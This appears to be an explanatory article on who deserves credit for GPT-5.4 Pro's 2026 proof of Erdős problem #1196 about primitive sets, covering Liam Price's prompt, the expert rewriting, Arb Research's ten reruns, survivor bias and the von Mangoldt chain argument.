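# Credit and authorship for the AI-assisted proof of Erdős problem #1196

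## What is Erdős problem #1196, and who took part in its solution?

Erdős problem #1196 is a question in number theory about how large certain sets of whole numbers can be. The Hungarian mathematicians Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed it in the 1960s. It stayed open until April 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro, a large language model from OpenAI, produced a proof. Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, had given the model the problem without knowing its history. Specialists found that the argument worked, rewrote it and extended its method. In early May, eight people, including Price, put their names to a paper about the proof.

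It is hard to name a single solver of the problem. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes it as the question Price "solved—or prompted ChatGPT to solve". The model wrote the first proof at Price's request, but he could not tell by himself whether it was right. Other people could judge that, and they also worked out why the proof was interesting.

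GPT-5.4 Pro was a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time. A prompt is the text that gives such a model the problem and any instructions, and the prompter is the person who supplies it. Price sent a single prompt, and the model produced its answer without further human help, which makes this an autonomous run.

### The problem

A primitive set is a set of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the whole numbers from 501 to 1,000, because even twice 501 is more than 1,000. The set {2, 3, 7, 12} is not primitive, because 2 and 3 both divide 12.

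Many primitive sets are infinite, so counting members is a poor way to compare them. Erdős instead used the sum of 1/(n log n) over every member n, where log is the natural logarithm. This is called the Erdős sum of the set. For {2, 3, 7, 11}, the four terms are about 0.7213, 0.3034, 0.0734 and 0.0379, which add up to about 1.136. Small numbers contribute the most, and the five hundred numbers from 501 to 1,000 together add only about 0.11.

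In 1935 Erdős proved that the Erdős sum of a primitive set, finite or infinite, never exceeds a fixed limit. He later conjectured that the set of all primes has the largest sum, about 1.6366. Jared Duker Lichtman proved this in 2022 as a doctoral student at Oxford, after four years of work on the question, according to Quanta Magazine's *Graduate Student's Side Project Proves Prime Number Conjecture*.

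The conjecture in problem #1196 is that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, its Erdős sum is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as x grows. The error may depend on x but not on the set, as Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1196*, a computer-readable version of the statement, makes explicit. The 1 cannot be replaced by a smaller number because of the sets of numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats (for k = 3, these are 8, 12, 18, 20 and so on). The smallest number in each set is 2 to the power k, so the sets meet the condition for any x once k is large enough, and Lichtman had already shown that their Erdős sums tend to 1 as k grows.

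The date of the conjecture is slightly uncertain. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, May 2026) gives the generally used date, 1966, in its abstract. The article in its reference list that contains the conjecture did not appear until 1970, in a colloquium volume. Lichtman (2022) dated the conjecture to 1968 in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*.

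Before April 2026, the best proven bound was 1.399 in place of 1. That bound is also in Lichtman's 2022 paper, and its method descends from Erdős's 1935 argument. The method assigns each member of the set a family of its multiples. The number 2 gets all the even numbers, 3 gets the odd multiples of 3, and 55 gets those multiples of 55 whose multiplier has no prime factor below 11. When the set is primitive, these families never overlap, so their densities (the shares of the whole numbers that they take up) add to at most 1. A nineteenth-century theorem of Franz Mertens turns this into a bound of about 1.781 on the Erdős sum. Lichtman showed that further multiples had to fit into the same space, which multiplied the bound by π/4, lowering it to 1.399.

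People in the field knew the problem well. Erdős repeated it in a 1980 survey, and Sárközy listed it among the open questions in 1997 and 2013. Lichtman tried to finish it after his 2022 proof but got stuck. This history matters for credit because Erdős left more than a thousand problems of widely varying difficulty, and some had stayed open mainly because they had received little attention. The problem was less prominent outside the field. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who is critical of the hype around AI mathematics, called the result "reasonably interesting" in Castelvecchi (2026), *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, a feature in *Nature*. He did not consider the earlier AI solutions of Erdős problems even that interesting.

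### From the run to the paper

The run took place on Monday 13 April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model took about 80 minutes to find the proof and another 30 to write it up as a paper. Price sent the result to Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate he had worked with before, and Barreto alerted experts. Price also posted the solution on erdosproblems.com, a catalogue of Erdős's problems with a page and comment thread for each. He must have posted it within days, because a commenter in the thread under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196* recalled analysing the model's reasoning log on 17 April.

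Specialists' first reactions were warm. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in the thread that the work exposed a link between how whole numbers factor into primes and the theory of Markov processes, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. He thought this link could matter well beyond this problem. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Lichtman, on the social network X, called the argument a "Book Proof", after the book in which Erdős said God keeps the most elegant proofs. Lichtman was praising the idea more than the text, though, and told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant.

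Meanwhile, the proof was undergoing a second kind of check in Lean, a programming language strict enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. A proof written in Lean is called a Lean formalization. Once it passes, little room for error remains, except that the statement in Lean may differ from the question people meant to ask. Castelvecchi reports that Barreto did the check with software from the start-up Math Inc., and that #1196 was a rare case in which the translation into Lean could run automatically. The check was still unfinished when The Decoder wrote about the proof.

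Scientific American published its report a little over a week after Price's post and corrected its description of the Erdős sum on 28 April. The German outlet Heise published *Creative solution* in late April. By then, Bloom's website listed the problem as solved and the proof as verified in Lean.

The paper followed in early May, when Tao announced it on his blog in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (What's new, 2026). The blog's feed dates the post to 3 May, not quite three weeks after the run. The paper's theorem on #1196 is somewhat stronger than the conjecture because it also shows that the error shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by log x. The same method settled a second conjecture of Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi, #1217 in the catalogue, and gave a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes.

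Tao described the paper as a work in progress. The group had released it early because of public interest and meant to formalize more of it before submitting it for publication. He divided work on a mathematical problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. He judged that AI tools had made the first two stages very fast here, but that experts still had to do the third slowly. This division also helps with questions of credit, because different parties did most of the work at each stage.

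### The people and the companies

Liam Price was the prompter. Accounts of his background conflict. Castelvecchi places him at home in southwest England and reports that he has no formal training in mathematics and did not attend university. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that he studied some mathematics in college but left before finishing. Both accounts could be true if the college was a British sixth-form college, which teaches pupils of about 16 to 18, but neither article says so. Physics World calls him an amateur from the United States, which appears to be a mistake. More important for his share of the credit, Price told Quanta Magazine that he does not understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from the models.

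Kevin Barreto, then in the second year of a mathematics degree at Queens' College, Cambridge, had some of the skills that Price lacked. He had solved one Erdős problem unaided by early December 2025, according to a profile in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, and he knew how to find mathematicians willing to check a proof. The two met in the summer of 2025 on a Discord server about AI, and in December they began to feed batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's models. On Christmas Day they announced a solution to #333, but learned within hours that Erdős had published one in 1977. They had their first real success in January 2026, with #728.

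Lichtman, who was at Stanford University by 2026, was the leading specialist on primitive sets, and the model's proof beat a record he had set. Tao, one of the most celebrated living mathematicians, had become a regular contributor to the Erdős website and informally tracked what AI achieves in mathematics. Together they shortened the model's proof to make its main idea easier to see.

The other four of the paper's eight authors are Yanyang Li of Southeast University in Nanjing, Jibran Iqbal Shah of the University of Toronto, Quanyu Tang of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and Boris Alexeev, who lists his affiliation as OpenAI, the company whose model produced the proof. Barreto, another author, had said on the forum that he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team, as The Decoder noted. Price lists no institution.

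Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, is not an author, though the episode would have been unlikely without him. In early 2023 he began to collect Erdős's scattered problems for his own use and put them on a website. He often had to decide how to interpret ambiguously worded problems. In August 2025 he added the comment function, and a community of professionals and amateurs formed around it. Price found the problem on the site, and much of the expert discussion took place in the problem's comment thread.

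Two companies supplied the AI systems. OpenAI built GPT-5.4 Pro and sold access to it through the ChatGPT Pro subscription. An AI researcher who wanted to encourage Price and Barreto gave each of them a subscription. Math Inc., based in California, develops Gauss, an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean. Alexeev and colleagues cite the company for the formalization of #1196 and say Gauss generated it. Castelvecchi names Barreto as the person who used the software, so more than one party could claim credit for the formalization.

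### Credit and authorship

Credit is any public recognition of a contribution, whether in a list of authors, a citation, a line of thanks or a headline. Authorship is narrower. It means being named as an author of a paper, and it brings responsibility for the paper's contents. Bloom has credit without authorship, since the eight authors thank him for creating and moderating the site. Similarly, GPT-5.4 Pro is named in the abstract and the statement on AI use but is not listed as an author. Price has both credit and authorship.

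The joint paper lists its eight authors alphabetically, from Alexeev to Tao. This is the usual practice in mathematics, including in papers on primitive sets such as those by Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi and by Lichtman and Pomerance. The order therefore doesn't rank contributions, unlike in many laboratory fields, where the first author did most of the work and the last heads the group. In his blog post, Tao attributes the successful query to "the fifth author", where "fifth" is only the alphabetical position of a surname beginning with P.

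Alphabetical order makes the paper's short citation awkward. Scientists shorten a long list of authors to its first name, so the *Nature* feature cites the paper as "B. Alexeev et al." Alexeev is an OpenAI employee whose recorded contributions include a Lean formalization of a different theorem, the one about the primes. The short citation omits the names of Price, Lichtman and Tao.

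## What did Liam Price do, and what did GPT-5.4 Pro do without him?

Price picked the problem, sent it to GPT-5.4 Pro with a few lines of instructions, then waited. The model chose the line of attack, found the argument and wrote it out. The best evidence for this is the publicly shared ChatGPT conversation, which Alexeev and colleagues link to in a footnote to their paper's disclosure of how they used AI.

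It is harder to say how much the result depended on Price, because that requires knowing what would have happened if he had spent that Monday differently. Part of the answer comes from ten later runs of the same model on the same problem.

### The prompt

The source for the prompt's wording is *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a discussion of the proof on the technology forum Hacker News. The user pr337h4m started the discussion, and another user copied the prompt into it from the chat.

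The prompt begins with an instruction not to search the internet. It describes the task as a test of how well the model can "craft non-trivial, novel and creative proofs" and gives the topic as number theory and primitive sets. The next instruction is to give "a full unconditional proof or disproof", meaning one that rests on no unproved assumption. The problem comes next, followed by a reminder that the argument "may require non-trivial, creative and novel elements".

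These instructions contain no mathematics, and apart from the name of the topic, they could accompany almost any open problem. They give no hint about whether the conjecture is true, what technique to try, or which earlier paper to build on.

These lines in the prompt may still have helped. One Hacker News user thought the ban on searching was "key", because the model might otherwise have treated the problem as too hard. Another replied that the model had been trained on the internet anyway. A third wondered whether the call for creativity had made the model more likely to try something unusual. Nobody there compared the prompt with a version that lacked these lines, so all three remarks are guesses. The choice of model probably mattered more, since a user who sent the same prompt to the free version of ChatGPT reported getting nowhere close.

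One comment on social media describes a prompt containing lemmas, which are smaller results used as steps towards a proof. If the comment were right, a person would have supplied part of the mathematics. The copied prompt contains no lemmas, but it has a placeholder where the text of the problem stood, so the copy alone cannot rule out that Price pasted in something more.

The other evidence makes that unlikely. Physics World reports that Price entered the problem statement "without other information". Alexeev and colleagues call the run autonomous, and they record human hints where people gave them. For the paper's short proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes, they say that people contributed the type of chain and suggested two lemmas, while GPT-5.4 Pro assisted. The social media comment may have mixed up the two proofs. Tao read the published chat closely and could not tell where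 the model's central idea had come from, which would be strange if the prompt had contained it. Price almost certainly supplied only the problem and the general instructions.

### One prompt and one answer

According to the chat, the model "thought" for 80 minutes and 17 seconds. Price did not steer it during that time. In the problem's comment thread, he called the result a "one-shot (supposed) solution". The word "supposed" was fair, because he could not check the proof himself.

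He contrasted it with his work on another Erdős problem, #851, which took more than 20 continuations, where the user sends the model back to the same problem, and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning in total. A prompter who does this has to keep judging whether the model is making progress, even if their messages contain no mathematics. Problem #1196 required no such judgement. Price may still have tried the problem earlier in another chat, as "one-shot" describes only the conversation that worked.

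The Decoder reported that the model spent half an hour writing up the proof, which already existed when that step began. The model converted the answer to LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use, and formatted it to look like a research article.

Price told Scientific American, "I didn't know what the problem was", and said that he sometimes gives Erdős problems to the AI to see what it comes up with. He and Barreto had started in a similar way, by giving randomly chosen open problems to a free version of ChatGPT. So there is no sign that he chose #1196 because he suspected the AI could solve it.

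Castelvecchi reports that the pair routinely feed a proposed solution back into ChatGPT, have it look for errors and make it try again until it responds that the proof looks correct. This catches some errors, but language models miss many and report some that do not exist. The accounts of #1196 do not mention this process. Price saw what "looked like a right solution" and sent it to Barreto, who alerted experts.

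### What the published reasoning leaves out

The chat is a good record of what Price did, but it is a poor record of the model's part because ChatGPT shows users only a summary of GPT-5.4 Pro's chain of thought, the long text in which it tries out ideas before answering. A participant in the comment thread on Bloom's problem page explained that AI companies fear "distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on their model's output.

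Tao had asked to see the model's reasoning to find out how much brute force it involved. The proof depends on a von Mangoldt chain, a random process that repeatedly divides a number by one of its prime-power factors. When he and others in the thread tried similar processes, their weights varied irregularly with the factors of each number, and the argument no longer worked directly. He suggested that the AI had in some sense been "lucky" to find the version that worked.

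After someone posted the link to the chat, Tao described what the summary contained. The model had an important part of the strategy early on. A primitive set contains at most one number from any chain in which each number divides the next. If a random chain contains each large number n with probability about 1/(n log n), the probabilities for the numbers in the set add up to roughly its Erdős sum, so that sum cannot be much above 1. About halfway through, the model seemed to drop this plan. It tried quite different approaches and at one point began to look for counterexamples. It then returned to random chains, but with weights closer to those in the older literature than to those in its final proof.

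The von Mangoldt function, which sets the probabilities in the final proof, does not appear in the summary, so the most interesting step is missing. Tao called the process chaotic and full of dead ends, but added that many mathematicians' early thoughts on a problem would look much the same.

Another participant, a computer scientist, tried to recover the missing step by continuing the original chat and asking GPT-5.4 Pro for a "provenance audit", an account of where each idea in its proof had come from. A related model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote his questions. Tao found the result somewhat helpful but inconclusive on the most critical points. He wanted to know where the von Mangoldt idea first came up and why the model had kept it when it abandoned so many others.

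The computer scientist then asked the model those two questions as well. According to the summary he posted, how the discovery happened remained partly unclear, but the winning approach had survived because its defects were "more repairable" than those of its rivals. This account is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how the search actually went, because the model produced it after the winning approach had been found. He had read that follow-up questions can bring out unspoken reasoning, especially if a model still has access to its hidden chain of thought. Nobody in the thread established that GPT-5.4 Pro had that access when it answered him.

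Someone else in the thread suggested a less mysterious origin. In a conversation about reconstructing the proof, GPT-5.4 Thinking had strongly favored weights that add up to log n, because otherwise a sum in the argument would not simplify. The von Mangoldt function is close to the obvious choice for such weights. The participant admitted that this reasoning was rather ad hoc, and it comes from a different model that was working backwards from a known answer. Still, it shows that the step did not require a wild guess.

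### Ten more runs

Tao also suggested that the summary might lack a clear strategy because there hadn't been one. People were running thousands of instances of these models on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes, so the proof of #1196 could be the product of "throwing things repeatedly at the wall and seeing what sticks". To test this, he proposed giving the same problem to further instances of the model with internet access turned off. He asked anyone who did so to announce the experiment in advance and commit to reporting the results, good or bad.

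Arb Research, a research consultancy, sent him ten separate runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on #1196. Another participant later obtained the running times from Gavin Leech of Arb and posted them with the length of each answer.

| Run | Running time | Length of answer (bytes) | Proof claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 min 11 s | 6,826 | No |
| 2 | 58 min 55 s | 5,477 | Yes |
| 3 | 57 min 4 s | 4,318 | Yes |
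| 4 | 52 min 10 s | 4,502 | Yes |
| 5 | 53 min 23 s | 4,060 | Yes |
| 6 | 47 min 23 s | 4,920 | Yes |
| 7 | 67 min 27 s | 4,933 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 min 11 s | 8,780 | No |
| 9 | 37 min 36 s | 5,919 | Yes |
| 10 | 62 min 37 s | 5,279 | Yes |

Eight runs produced a claimed proof. In the other two, the model only rated the conjecture as plausible, and these two answers were the longest. Leech was unsure what had happened in run 8, which stopped after two minutes and may have failed for technical reasons. The other nine runs took between 37 and 68 minutes, all quicker than Price's run.

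The eight successes are the model's own claims, which Tao counted after what he called a quick reading. At least some of them contain real mathematics. Tao was interested in how runs 4 and 7 built their random chains, by attaching a random timer to each possible prime factor. Alexeev and colleagues later wrote that a process described in their paper had been implicit in several of the proofs from Arb. Several runs also reached a sharper inequality that participants in the thread had derived themselves.

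Almost all the runs used a random chain, as Price's had. In many of them, the model called this the "Lubell method", after one of the mathematicians behind a classical inequality with a similar proof. It never highlighted the von Mangoldt chain, the most distinctive feature of the proof Price had posted. Arb had asked the model not to search the internet but had not blocked it from doing so, so it might have looked up that proof. If it had, the von Mangoldt chain would probably have turned up in the runs.

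The reruns are strong evidence that Price's result was not a fluke. Tao concluded that there were several natural ways to proceed, which made the problem "actually quite tractable". The model may have been lucky to find the particular chain it did on 13 April, but it had other ways to reach a proof. Its success rate is less certain. It succeeded in eight of ten attempts, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%.

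They also reduce the importance of Price's prompt. The thread does not give Arb's exact wording, so Arb may have reused his. If it did, the model still did not need Price himself, since anyone could copy and send the text. If Arb used a different prompt, Price's wording was not essential either.

Readers on Hacker News made less careful attempts after the news broke. One used the newer GPT-5.5 Pro and got an answer in 17 minutes, with the same kind of error bound as the joint paper. Another got an answer at once, with no visible reasoning, and suspected that the system had stored an earlier reply or passed the question to a different model. These attempts add little to Arb's ten attempts because no experts checked the answers and nobody controlled which system produced them.

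### Survivor bias

Before #1196, Tao had warned about survivor bias, the mistake of judging from successes while the failures stay out of sight. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports his complaint that negative results with AI rarely get published, while positive ones go viral. It also describes a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven track attempts on Erdős problems. The database showed success rates of only one to two per cent, with the successes clustered around easier problems. At one per cent, a thousand attempts would yield about ten proofs, and someone who followed only the news would hear only about those ten.

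This bias can arise when a person runs a model many times on one problem and reports only the run that worked. Arb's experiment addresses this for #1196 because Arb shared the failures as well as the successes. The experiment did not fully meet Tao's conditions, since the thread contains no announcement made before the results.

People may also try a model on many problems and report only the ones it solves. Arb's runs cannot correct for that, because Arb chose #1196 after it was known to be solvable. The eight-in-ten figure applies to this problem and would be badly misleading as an estimate for open Erdős problems in general.

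A later benchmark gives a better idea of how often AI systems solve open Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 problems that were open in August 2026, which Bloom selected for interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on his website. An AI system scores on a problem by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean without human help. Epoch AI (2026), the research group that runs the benchmark, lets each model try every problem once and stops each attempt at $300 or 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model than the one Price used, scored 3%, or about two of the 68 problems.

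That is much closer to what Tao had asked for, because the list was fixed beforehand and every failure counts. The gap between 3% and eight in ten does not mean that the later model was worse, because the benchmark used harder problems and a stricter standard of proof. By August, #1196 and other problems that AI could solve were no longer open, so the benchmark drew on what remained, and it required proofs in Lean rather than ordinary prose. Epoch AI's page lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved since then, whether by its own test runs, by other uses of AI or by people working without it.

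### Would someone else have asked?

If the model could solve the problem most of the time, someone else with a subscription could probably have obtained a proof. Someone else had already done so with an earlier problem that Price and Barreto solved using GPT-5.4 Pro. In *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI congratulates the pair as the people who "first elicited" a solution from the model to that problem, an unsolved one in another of its collections. A user named Geby Jaff elicited a solution shortly afterwards. Epoch AI then found that three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, could each solve the problem at least some of the time. "Elicited" is a good word here because the pair were the first to draw out a solution that others could draw out too.

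None of this shows when someone else would have asked the model about #1196. Before 13 April nobody knew the model could solve it. Finding out by Arb's method would have meant running the model ten times on every open problem, which is 6,520 runs even at the August count of 652. Price was one of a fairly small number of people who kept trying problems without knowing which ones the model could solve. He was lucky with this one, but he had also made many earlier attempts.

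Lichtman, who knew the problem far better than Price, had also turned to AI. He wrote in the thread that he had periodically been asking Noam Brown at OpenAI and, more recently, Freddie Manners at Google DeepMind, with mixed results and only for small cases. He said these efforts concerned an optimization problem from his own approach, in which he hoped to extend his 2022 method from the largest prime factors of a number to more and more of them. Price knew of no approach, so he gave the model the bare conjecture. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Price did not know the usual first move, so his prompt could not lead the model into it. This was not really a skill, and an expert could also have sent the bare conjecture, but Price's ignorance did no harm and may have helped.

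The reruns also don't show what another user would have done with the answer. One of the Hacker News users who repeated the prompt got a result after about 20 minutes and wrote that he wished he knew enough mathematics to tell whether it worked. Another user advised him to have the model formalize it in Lean, and others objected that he would still need to know whether the Lean statement matched the original problem. Price was in much the same position on 13 April, but he could send the proof to Barreto, and he posted it where specialists would see it.

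## What was the idea in the model's proof, and was it new?

The proof compares a primitive set with a random process that starts at a large number and keeps dividing until it reaches 1. The process can land on at most one member of a primitive set, which limits how large the set's Erdős sum can be. Mathematicians had used similar comparisons for decades in another field, and the formulas in the proof were standard. The rule for choosing the divisor at each step was new.

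### Dividing at random

The rule comes from the von Mangoldt function, written Λ. If q is a prime or a power of a prime, Λ(q) is the natural logarithm of that prime, so Λ(2), Λ(4) and Λ(8) all equal log 2. For every other number, Λ is 0. The values of Λ over all the divisors of n add up to log n. For 12, the divisors with nonzero values are 2, 3 and 4, and log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. This identity is another way to state that every whole number has only one factorization into primes.

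Dividing each of these values by log n therefore gives probabilities that add up to 1. The von Mangoldt chain moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. From 12 it goes to 6 with probability 0.279 (q = 2), to 3 with probability 0.279 (q = 4) and to 4 with probability 0.442 (q = 3). It then applies the same rule to the new number, and so on down to 1. There are five possible routes:

| Route from 12 | Probability | Where it meets {4, 6} | Where it meets {2, 3} |
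|---|---|---|---|
| 12 → 6 → 3 → 1 | 0.108 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 → 6 → 2 → 1 | 0.171 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 → 4 → 2 → 1 | 0.221 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 → 4 → 1 | 0.221 | 4 | nowhere |
| 12 → 3 → 1 | 0.279 | nowhere | 3 |

Each number on a route divides all the numbers before it, so no route can pass through two members of a primitive set. The probabilities of hitting each member therefore sum to at most 1. The sum is 0.721 for {4, 6} and 0.779 for {2, 3}.

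### From one number to the bound

A chain that starts at 12 gives information only about divisors of 12. To cover the whole conjecture, the proof must start the chain from many numbers, in proportions that make it hit every n ≥ x with weight 1/(n log n), n's contribution to the Erdős sum. The version of the proof in the joint paper by Alexeev and colleagues does this as follows.

We can picture placing sand on the numbers from x up to a much larger number X and letting every grain follow the chain downwards. We want an amount 1/(n log n) to pass through each n. If this holds for all the numbers above n, then a share Λ(q)/log(nq) of the sand at nq moves to n, an amount of Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)). Summing over all q gives the total that n receives.

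An estimate by Franz Mertens makes this sum easy to approximate. If one adds up Λ(q)/q for all q up to y, the result is log y, give or take a bounded error. On average, then, Λ(q)/q behaves like 1/q, and an integral can replace the sum. With L for log n and u for log q, the total that n receives is roughly

(1/n) ∫₀^∞ du/(L + u)² = 1/(nL) = 1/(n log n).

So n receives almost exactly the amount that should pass through it. A more careful calculation shows that it never receives too much. A number near 1,000 gets at most about 95% of its weight from above, and a number near a million at most about 98%. Adding fresh sand to n can make up this shortfall, but there would be no way to remove a surplus.

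The sand that passes through the members of a primitive set now equals the set's Erdős sum. No grain passes through two members, so the Erdős sum is at most the total amount of sand. To find that total, it is enough to count the sand as it drops below x, since every grain does so exactly once. A number n below x receives sand directly from the numbers nq that are at least x. The same integral, now starting at u = log x − log n, gives this amount as about 1/(n log x). Over all n below x, the total is about

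(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(x − 1)) / log x.

For large x, the sum in brackets exceeds log x by about 0.58. When x is a million, the fraction is 14.39/13.82, or about 1.04. The error in Mertens' estimate adds another term that shrinks at the same rate. The Erdős sum is therefore at most 1 + O(1/log x), where O(1/log x) is an error no larger than some constant divided by log x. The bound does not depend on X, so it also holds for infinite sets.

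### What the model wrote

The human authors rewrote the argument into this form, but the von Mangoldt weights were already in the model's output. In the thread on Bloom's problem page, Tao described them as a prominent feature of the original run. In his blog post about the paper, he credits the AI-assisted proofs with the "key innovation", the switch to the von Mangoldt chain, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". The chain's name and the general theory around it came later, from the thread and the paper.

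It is less clear how much the model's text used probability. Castelvecchi reports that GPT solved the problem in the language in which Erdős had posed it and, according to Tao, made the link to probability only implicitly. Lichtman wrote on X that the von Mangoldt function made it possible to keep the terminology of analysis throughout. Yet Tao called the random-chain plan in the summary of the model's reasoning "essentially what the final proof is". These accounts are compatible if the model planned with a random chain but wrote the proof mostly in terms of sums and weights. Translating between the two is easy, and the joint paper includes a version of the proof without any random process.

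The proof's main idea was hard to find in the text. Tao complained in the thread that AI-generated proofs, including this one, tend to cover routine steps at length without emphasizing the most original ones.

### The route from 1935

Earlier work on the problem relied mainly on the largest prime factor of each number. Erdős's 1935 method assigns each member of the set a family of its multiples. This amounts to a chain that repeatedly divides a number by its largest prime factor, so from 12 it can only go 12 → 4 → 2 → 1. Alexeev and colleagues call this the Mertens chain and find it implicit in much of the later literature, including Lichtman and Pomerance's *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets* (2019) and Lichtman's 2022 proof.

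The Mertens chain moves down deterministically, but it has a random counterpart that starts at 1 and moves up by multiplying by primes that never get smaller. This upward chain hits some numbers n much more often than others, relative to their weights 1/(n log n). It hits 1,024, a power of 2, with probability 1/1,024, which is almost seven times its weight. It hits a large prime p with probability only about 0.56/(p log p). A bound for all primitive sets has to cover the worst case, so it is too large by a factor of 1/0.56, or about 1.78. This factor comes from Mertens' theorem on products over primes. The new proof uses his estimate for the sum of Λ(q)/q, which does not contain the factor.

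No refinement of a method that uses only the largest prime could have removed the factor. Lichtman had introduced a condition weaker than primitivity that makes this precise. A set is L-primitive if repeatedly removing the largest prime factor from one member never produces another member. The set {3, 12} is L-primitive even though 3 divides 12, because this process takes 12 to 4 and then to 2, but never to 3. Erdős's argument works for every L-primitive set, and for those sets 1.78 is the best possible bound as x grows. Any proof of the conjecture therefore had to use more than L-primitivity.

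Lichtman reached 1.399 by also using the second-largest prime factor. Using more prime factors led to a complicated optimization problem over a multidimensional integral, and he wrote on the problem page that it was satisfying to see this "Gordian knot" cut. The von Mangoldt chain avoids this optimization problem because it can remove any of a number's prime factors, although it favors the large ones.

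Specialists did not immediately agree on what Tao's "wrong turn at move one" had been. Tao first wrote in the thread that the literature had moved the problem into a continuous setting. Another participant objected that Erdős's argument is not continuous, since it sorts whole numbers into classes, and that it was if anything "too discrete" because it puts each number entirely into one class. Tao then rephrased his point, saying that the older arguments tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, whereas the new ones tracked all its prime factors. Castelvecchi gives another version, based on comments on various platforms, in which people went wrong by translating the problem into probability.

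The objection about classes fits the mathematics well. The Mertens chain has one fixed choice where the von Mangoldt chain spreads the choice over several divisors. Alexeev and colleagues also show that putting the Mertens chain and its weights into one of their proofs of #1196 gives Erdős's old bound of 1.78. It took 91 years to make what was, in hindsight, the decisive step of replacing the Mertens chain with the von Mangoldt chain.

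### Older ingredients

The idea of using a random chain goes back to work on Sperner's theorem. In 1928 Emanuel Sperner determined the largest number of subsets of a finite set one can choose so that none contains another. For a set of four elements, the answer is six, achieved by taking all the pairs. David Lubell published a very short proof in 1966, the year usually given for the conjecture in #1196. He put the elements in random order and added them one at a time, which produces a chain of growing subsets. Each subset of size k appears in the chain with probability 1 divided by the number of subsets of that size. A family in which no subset contains another includes at most one subset from the chain, so the probabilities for the subsets in the family add up to at most 1.

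This is the first step of the proof of #1196, with containment in place of divisibility. For products of different primes, one number divides another exactly when its set of primes is contained in the other's. The divisors of 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 correspond to the subsets of {2, 3, 5, 7}, and the largest primitive set among them is {6, 10, 14, 15, 21, 35}, the six products of two primes. Alexeev and colleagues write that one can view their arguments as generalizations of Lubell's.

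Number theory also had precedents for random division. In the thread, Tao mentioned the Ramaré identity, a tool for studying functions over short intervals. It implicitly contains a process that removes one of a number's prime factors, chosen with equal probability. This process does not come close to preserving the weight 1/(n log n), so it would not have solved #1196, but it led Tao to remark that such processes seemed to be "secretly present" in much of the literature.

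There was a general reason to expect that a suitable chain existed. In his post, Tao combines a theorem by Richard Stanley with linear programming, the theory of optimizing under linear constraints, to show that whenever a bound of this kind holds for all primitive sets, some random choice of chains proves it. Anyone who had framed the conjecture this way would have known what to look for. This result does not show how to construct the chains, though, which was the hard part.

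### Luck and originality

Tao had called the model "lucky" because of similar processes, one of which removes a single prime at a time. From 12, it goes to 6 with probability 0.558 and to 4 with probability 0.442. Barreto found a formula for a weight that this process preserves exactly, but the weight has an extra factor that depends on repeated primes and equals one half for 12.

The mathematician Will Sawin replied in the thread that the success of the von Mangoldt chain was "not exactly luck". The share that passes from nq to n depends on q and on the size of nq, but not on which primes divide n, so a weight that varies smoothly with n can remain smooth. Sawin also pointed out that each of these processes preserves many different weights, and that the awkward factor came from how Barreto had obtained an explicit formula. Tao agreed, and concluded that both processes should nearly preserve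 the weight 1/(n log n).

This weakens the case for luck, because a neighboring rule might have worked as well. The reruns weaken it further, since most of them produced a claimed proof using other chains. Sawin still suspected some luck, because AI systems did not yet do well enough on similar problems for him to expect them to always find such things.

Lichtman supported his "Book Proof" verdict by writing that the proof became strikingly compact in hindsight, but that its construction was "quite special among many similar variations". The claim about its construction now looks a little too strong, given what Sawin and the reruns showed. His other argument holds up better. He had thought about the problem for seven years and discussed it with several leading number theorists, and none of them had found this approach. Castelvecchi reports that Lichtman compared it on X to a new chess opening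 that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". But one online account of his posts says he called the proof "clever" rather than "original".

Tao's remark about the wrong turn also describes an overlooked opening, but it makes the achievement sound smaller. He told Scientific American that the problem was "maybe easier than expected" and that there had been "some kind of mental block". A fairly easy proof can still be new. Tao considered the proof "a nice achievement" whose long-term significance was still uncertain.

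Daniel Litt's comment, "reasonably interesting", is useful because he is a mathematician who was not an author of the joint paper. Castelvecchi does not give Litt's reasons, but reports that he thinks the models have superhuman knowledge of existing mathematics and strong reasoning, and is puzzled that they are not already making big discoveries. On that view, one would expect them to make connections like the one between Lubell's method and the von Mangoldt function.

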